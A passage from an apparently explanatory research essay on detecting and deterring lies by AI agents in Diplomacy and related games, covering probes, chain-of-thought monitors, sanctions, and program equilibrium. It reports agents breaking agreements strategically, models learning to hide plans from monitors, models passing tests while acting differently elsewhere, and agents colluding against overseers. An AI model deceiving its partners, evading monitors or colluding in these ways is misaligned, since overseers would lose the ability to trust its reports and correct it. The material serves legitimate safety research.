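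If the detector misses one lie in five and its errors are independent, at least one of the five lies will get through in 67% of games, and one may be enough to take Belgium. When a player lies less often, a smaller share of the blocked messages are lies. If France told only one lie in 130 messages, about 24% of the blocked messages would be lies, even at a 2% false-alarm rate.

The table keeps recall the same at both false-alarm rates, but a stricter threshold normally catches fewer lies. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, a probe for false statements with an AUROC of 0.979 caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases at a 2% false-alarm rate but only 18.9% at 1%. If France's messages produced the same rates, the stricter threshold would wrongly flag about one fewer honest message per game but miss four of the five lies instead of two.

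Sending flagged messages to a second check, such as a chain-of-thought monitor, can reduce false alarms. If the monitor confirmed 90% of the lies it received and wrongly confirmed 10% of the honest messages, combining it with the detector in the second row of the table would block 3.6 lies and only 1.25 honest messages. This assumes that the detector's and monitor's errors are independent, which is doubtful if some lies are hard for both to detect.

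### Observing the plan or training against it

A developer can use a monitor or a probe to log or block suspicious messages. Blocking a lie doesn't make the model any less likely to attempt another, so the developer might also train the model by penalizing it whenever the monitor or probe finds a lie. But this training can teach the model to hide its plan instead of changing it.

Davies and Bearman warn of this risk when training penalizes the content of a chain of thought. If the detector used in training raises fewer alarms afterward, France may be lying less or may have become harder to catch. To tell which, the developer would need separate evidence, such as how often France breaks its promises or the results of a detector not used in training.

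Developers can also put pressure on the reasoning by accident. Hollinsworth and colleagues refer to numerous incidents of this during the training of leading models. In a game, this could happen if a developer rewarded France for its score while a monitor was blocking messages, because the messages the monitor let through would affect what the model learned.

Training can make a model harder to read even when it doesn't involve a detector. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that probes transferred better between sycophancy and other kinds of falsehood in base models than in the chat models made from them. Cooney and colleagues' "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a prompt told a model to hide what it believed about the user's gender, but did much worse when the model had been trained to hide it. A probe that worked before a model learned to play Diplomacy might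 therefore need retesting afterwards.

Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly publish measures of how well monitoring works, so that others can see when it gets worse. They argue that developers would then harm their reputations by letting monitoring deteriorate. They also concede that OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline and released the model anyway.

### What each method can check

Cicero's filter could check only what Cicero said about its own moves in the current turn. A probe for false statements could in principle also check a claim about a rumour from Italy, an excuse for a late reply, or a seller's lowest price. If France promises peace for next year while planning to attack that year, a monitor could find the plan in France's reasoning.

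Probes mostly can't detect statements that are true but misleading. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude them, and Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, suggest that this gap may be large. In 1,100 games of Among Us, they found that language models deceived mainly through vague or hedged statements and seldom told outright lies. A chain-of-thought monitor could catch the remark about Norway, but only if France had written down its reason for making it.

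If France changes its plan and doesn't tell England, a probe has no message to score. Just before orders are due, the developer could privately ask France, "Is everything you told England this turn still true?" If France falsely says yes, a probe might detect the lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a similar question to find hidden actions, but their main tests didn't cover outdated promises.

Cicero's filter also let the developers see which order a message contradicted, because it compared each message with specific orders. A probe produces only a score. The filter could catch honest mistakes too, such as Cicero offering support that its orders didn't include. A probe for knowing falsehoods should miss these, because the model believes what it is saying. The probe may also miss a promise that France makes before deciding what to do.

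Most importantly, Cicero's planner had no reason to supply false orders, but a language model could write misleading reasoning or store orders that it intends to replace. To guard against this, a developer could ask the model whether it intends to submit its stored orders and use a probe to check the answer. The check would have to be repeated whenever the orders changed, and a model that answered honestly but then changed its mind just before submitting would still pass.

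## What other players can check and punish

A developer can read an agent's stored plan or its reasoning and run probes on its activations. England, playing against that agent, sees only the messages it receives, the board, and the orders that everyone reveals at the end of the turn. It can use these to spot a suspicious offer before orders are due, and to retaliate afterwards if the agent breaks a promise. If England could also read the agent's code, it could sometimes know in advance that a promise was safe to believe.

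### Offers that are too good to be true

Much of the research on human lies in Diplomacy uses twelve games that Denis Peskov and colleagues collected for a 2020 paper. Players marked each message as true or a lie when they sent it, and recipients marked whether they believed it (*It Takes Two to Negotiate*, 2023). The senders marked 842 of 17,289 messages, just under 5%, as lies. In *Should I Trust You?* (2025), Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues sorted these lies by type and found that only 286 were mainly about moves. Others were false excuses or claims of loyalty. *PU-Lie* (2025) quotes one in which Italy asks England "We're friends, right?" and says it has been truthful all game. England couldn't check a message like that against the board.

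Wongkamjan and colleagues built a detector for lies about moves. It doesn't need access to the sender's plan, and works in four steps:

1. A program translates a message into the orders the sender promises to give and the orders it wants the recipient to give.
2. Cicero's model of play suggests what each player might do instead.
3. Cicero's value model estimates how well each player would do under different combinations of these orders.
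4. A classifier combines the estimates with the wording of the message and decides whether it is a lie.

Suppose France tells England, "Send your fleet to Norway and I'll stay out of Belgium." Let e be the orders England would otherwise give and ê the ones France suggests. Let f be an attack on Belgium and f̂ the orders France promises. The detector calculates three differences in expected score:

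bait = u_England(ê, f̂) − u_England(e, f̂)

switch = u_England(ê, f̂) − u_England(ê, f)

edge = u_France(ê, f) − u_France(e, f)

The bait is what England would gain by accepting if France kept its word. The switch is what England would lose if it accepted and France attacked. The edge is how much more an attack would be worth to France if England accepted. In an invented example, England expects 0.18 of the final score if it takes Norway in peace, 0.15 if it stays at home in peace, and 0.12 if it leaves and France attacks. France's attack is worth 0.20 to France if the English fleet leaves and 0.16 if it stays. The bait is then 0.03 (0.18 − 0.15), the switch 0.06 (0.18 − 0.12) and the edge 0.04 (0.20 − 0.16), so England should be suspicious.

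However, an honest offer could have the same three values, because they show that France has an opportunity and a motive to lie, but not what it intends. In the main test, the detector wrongly flagged one honest message, in which Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian move. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its promise.

That test used 1,000 messages from the Peskov games, 80 of them lies. The table gives each method's recall and its precision, which is the share of flagged messages that were lies.

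| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Game values and wording | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| Language model judging the message directly | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Language model comparing promised orders with predicted ones | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Earlier detector trained on the Peskov games | 26.3% | 17.1% |

The game-value method flagged only 20 messages, and 19 were lies. With so few flagged messages, its true precision could plausibly be as low as 75%. The language model that judged messages directly caught more than half the lies, but it flagged 45.5% of all messages when only 8% were lies. This was barely better than flagging messages at random. The model was small (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters), so a stronger one might do much better.

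Wongkamjan and colleagues also tried the detector on a larger collection of games, some of them with Cicero. Nobody had labelled the lies in these games, so reviewers compared the messages the detector flagged with the senders' final orders, and judged 72.7% of those messages deceptive. This method counts a sincere promise that the sender later broke as a lie, and it can't measure how many lies the detector missed.

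In the main test, 41 of the 61 missed lies contained no proposal that the program could translate into orders. Correcting the translations by hand raised recall only to 30%. The detector would therefore probably miss France's remark that Norway is empty, because France promises nothing in it. A player who knew how the detector worked could also try to evade it by making less generous offers or not naming moves. The detector's advantage is that it can warn England before the fleet leaves.

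### Agreements between agents that can break them

England can also deter lies by punishing broken promises. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, using Diplomacy agents that make formal agreements instead of writing in English. Every agreement covers only the next turn, and a program can check exactly whether a player has kept it.

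The researchers used two protocols. In the first, two agents make peace if both propose it. Neither may then move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else do so. An agent proposes peace if it does better with the agreement than without it in its simulations of the next turn.

In the second protocol, agents agree on exact orders. Each may propose one complete set of orders for itself and another player, and each then chooses among the proposals that involve it. Two players have a deal only if they choose the same one. To find offers that both might accept, the agents look for a large value of

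(gain to one player) × (gain to the other),

where each gain is relative to having no deal. A deal that raises France's chance of winning by four percentage points and England's by one has a product of 4. One that raises both by three has a product of 9, so France would rather propose that one.

When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical agents that couldn't. With peace agreements alone, they won up to 56% more often. The researchers then let some agents break their word. A "simple deviator" agrees to a deal and then chooses its orders as if it hadn't. A "conditional deviator" assumes its partner will keep the deal and looks for the orders that best exploit this. Conditional deviators won two or three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements, depending on the protocol.

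Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. One type of agent stops making agreements with a player who has broken one. The other, a sanctioning agent, attacks the deviator's prospects for the rest of the game by choosing orders that maximize

V(own) − α · V(deviator),

where V is a player's estimated chance of winning and α was set to 1. Suppose one set of orders gives England a 20% chance and France, which has just betrayed it, a 25% chance. Another gives England 17% and France 15%. These score −5 and +2 percentage points, so England chooses the second. It gives up three points of its own to take ten from France.

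Cutting off contact greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes eliminated it. Sanctions worked better. When most players were sanctioning agents, deviators won much less often than the sanctioning agents did. The researchers then trained a more patient deviator against six sanctioning agents. This deviator kept every agreement until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively.

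| Trained deviator | Peace agreements | Agreements on exact orders |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Extra wins relative to a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn on which it broke its word | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of those games, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Share of those games it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The agent won more than half the games in which it broke an agreement, but this doesn't show that breaking agreements caused the wins. It waited until its opponents were weak, so it was probably already ahead. Its overall advantage was small, and the threat of sanctions made it keep nearly all its agreements even though it had no commitment to honesty.

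The defence isn't fully stable, though, because sanctions also harm the agent that imposes them. An agent that learns from experience may stop imposing them or start breaking its own agreements. Kramár and colleagues therefore describe a population of sanctioning agents as only near an equilibrium.

### What retaliation misses

Sanctions work in these games because everyone sees the orders, so an agent that promises peace and then attacks can't hide it. But sanctions based on orders punish broken promises rather than lies. If France promises to stay out of Belgium while planning to attack it, then calls off the attack, England has nothing to punish. The lie does no harm that turn, but it may leave England trusting France more than it should.

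Players can also punish someone who did not lie. If France makes a sincere promise, changes its plan and warns England, its attack still breaks the agreement, and Kramár and colleagues' agents would punish it as they would a lie. They would also punish a language model that meant to give support but wrote the order incorrectly. It would be fairer to excuse changes that a player announces in time, which would also give France a reason to send the warning. No rule against breaking agreements would punish France for staying silent about Belgium if it had promised nothing.

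Retaliation also deters a player only if enough turns remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that France gains 0.03 of the final score at once by breaking a promise, then loses 0.01 for each later turn of retaliation. With five turns left, it would lose 0.05, so it does better to keep its word. With two turns left, it would lose only 0.02, so it does better to break the promise. On the last turn, no one has time to retaliate, so France would keep the full 0.03.

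England can work this out too, and may stop believing France's promises near the end. France then has less future cooperation to lose on the turn before, so the same problem can arise on that turn and on earlier ones. Cicero's league games could have this problem because they stopped at a fixed date. Kramár and colleagues suggest that playing several games against the same opponents, reputation systems, or something like a court could help. Reputation systems only work if players can recognize each other from one game to the next.

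### Promises in code

A player who can read an opponent's code before the move doesn't have to rely on later punishment. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains it with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

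Without access to each other's code, both players should defect. But if both submit a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to a program that always defects, the other's CliqueBot detects the different text and also defects, so the player who switched gets 0. Neither player gains by changing programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

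CliqueBot is fragile because it defects against a cooperative program that differs from it by a single character. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") avoids this by searching for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates only if it finds one. The table gives the payoff to the program in each row.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | CliqueBot | DupocBot |
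|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Always defect | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DupocBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, which says that a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement. Here the statement is that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If a short enough proof of it existed, DupocBot would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can prove this conditional, so it can also prove the statement, and both programs find that proof and cooperate.

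This works in games played only once, so it could also work on the last turn of Diplomacy. France could submit a program that supports England into Holland if England's program will keep its side of the deal, and defends otherwise. England wouldn't have to trust France's goodwill or threaten to punish France later.

Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of programs in which the more successful ones spread. Every population drawn from a set of eight programs ended in full cooperation, but 2.5% of those drawn from one of the larger sets did not.

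### Language models that read each other's strategies

Proofs about arbitrary programs are rarely practical. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Attempts to analyse the code failed so badly that the three best entries ignored it and played randomly. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other players' strategies.

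Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They showed models 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they also scrambled all the other names. Programs that made random choices were harder to judge. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a model that is wrong one time in eight could easily misjudge a program written to look cooperative.

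The researchers then had copies of Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, and let each copy read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. They told some copies to avoid deception, some to deceive where it helped, and others just to maximize their payoff. Only the deceptive copies often wrote code meant mainly to mislead. These copies exploited the cooperative ones to some degree but didn't substantially outperform their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated which types would spread, cooperation and deception could each survive in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a game about collecting coins, the payoff maximizers displaced both.

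Glass used strategies written in plain English instead of code. In each round, one player either shared a sum equally or kept it all. A language model read both players' strategies and made the decision that the deciding player's strategy implied. The most successful of nine strategies was to share only with players who would share in return. Always sharing came eighth, and always taking came last. Two other language models agreed with the original judge on 78 and 79 of the 81 decisions.

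Misreadings were rare but could lead to large losses. With Glass's payoffs, a player who misses out on one share loses about five times as much as a player who shares once unnecessarily. Unlike Diplomacy, the set-up also guarantees that players follow the strategies they publish, because the judge carries them out.

### Why a network's weights are harder to trust

A language model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, are also a kind of program, and the theory allows players to exchange them. But England would learn little from France's weights, because they contain no line such as "keep promises about Belgium", and nobody knows how to prove that a large model will behave that way. Probes can give some evidence, but their results may not carry over to new kinds of lies.

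England could still check whether France's weights were identical to its own, much as CliqueBot compares program text, but that wouldn't be enough either. CliqueBot cooperates with copies of itself because its code contains that rule, whereas copies of a language model may have different prompts and no such rule. In the Diner's Dilemma, copies of GPT-5.2 broke nearly all the announcements they made to each other.

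Black-box tests deter betrayal only if the model can't tell a test from a real game. Otherwise, it can keep its promises on every test and behave differently elsewhere. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what they do in this way, without changing what the other observes, the game has the same pure-strategy outcomes as it would if neither could observe anything. England would also need assurance that the model it examined was the one giving France's orders.

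A more promising approach is for France's developer to publish the code of a wrapper that would reject any orders from the network that broke a promise without enough warning. The game's host would run this code, so France couldn't switch it off. England wouldn't need to understand the network, and the rule would hold even on the last turn.

Checking a promise made in English would require another language model to translate it, and that translation is the weak point. Standard agreements like those of Kramár and colleagues would avoid this step but cover fewer kinds of promises.

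### The cost of being visible

England can exploit a plan that it can read, which is why Cicero filtered out messages that gave too much away. A published rule is safer than a published plan, because the rule can depend on what the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that always cooperates loses to one that always defects, but DupocBot can't be exploited like this even by an opponent that can read all its code.

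A rule against lying can give away a player's plans. If England knows that France never lies, it can ask, "Are you going to attack Belgium?" An evasive answer reveals the attack unless France also refuses to answer when it plans no attack. The rule also helps France, because England has more reason to believe its offers of support.

Visibility can also harm players outside the agreement. Duclaux and colleagues found that programs generally cooperated more when they could see more of each other, and warn that this could help AI agents collude against the people overseeing them. In Diplomacy, two agents that can read each other's code could form an unusually reliable alliance against five people who can't.

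Meta's team concealed that Cicero was an AI, partly because players in an earlier experiment had tried to find the agent and attack it. Sanctions encourage honesty only when they depend on what a player has done, so attacking an agent for being an AI gives it no incentive to keep its word.

Concealment protected Cicero from this, but it also kept opponents from rewarding it for the honesty constraint. Zijlstra, a Diplomacy player and co-author of the Cicero paper, says in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that Cicero had a good strategic reason to avoid lying. But its opponents could judge it only by its conduct, as they would a person, and they had no indication that its messages came from its current plan.

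Disclosure alone might not have helped much. The players in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* knew they were playing against a computer, and they lied to Cicero more often than to each other and were quicker to suspect it of lying. For players to trust the constraint itself, Meta would have had to give them a way to check it.

The agent could deposit its plan with the game's host every time it sends a message. The host would keep the plans secret during play and publish them after the game. England could then tell whether France had lied about Belgium or changed its mind later, which the final orders can't show. But England could act on this only in a later game, and a language model that expected the inspection could still deposit plans it didn't intend to follow.
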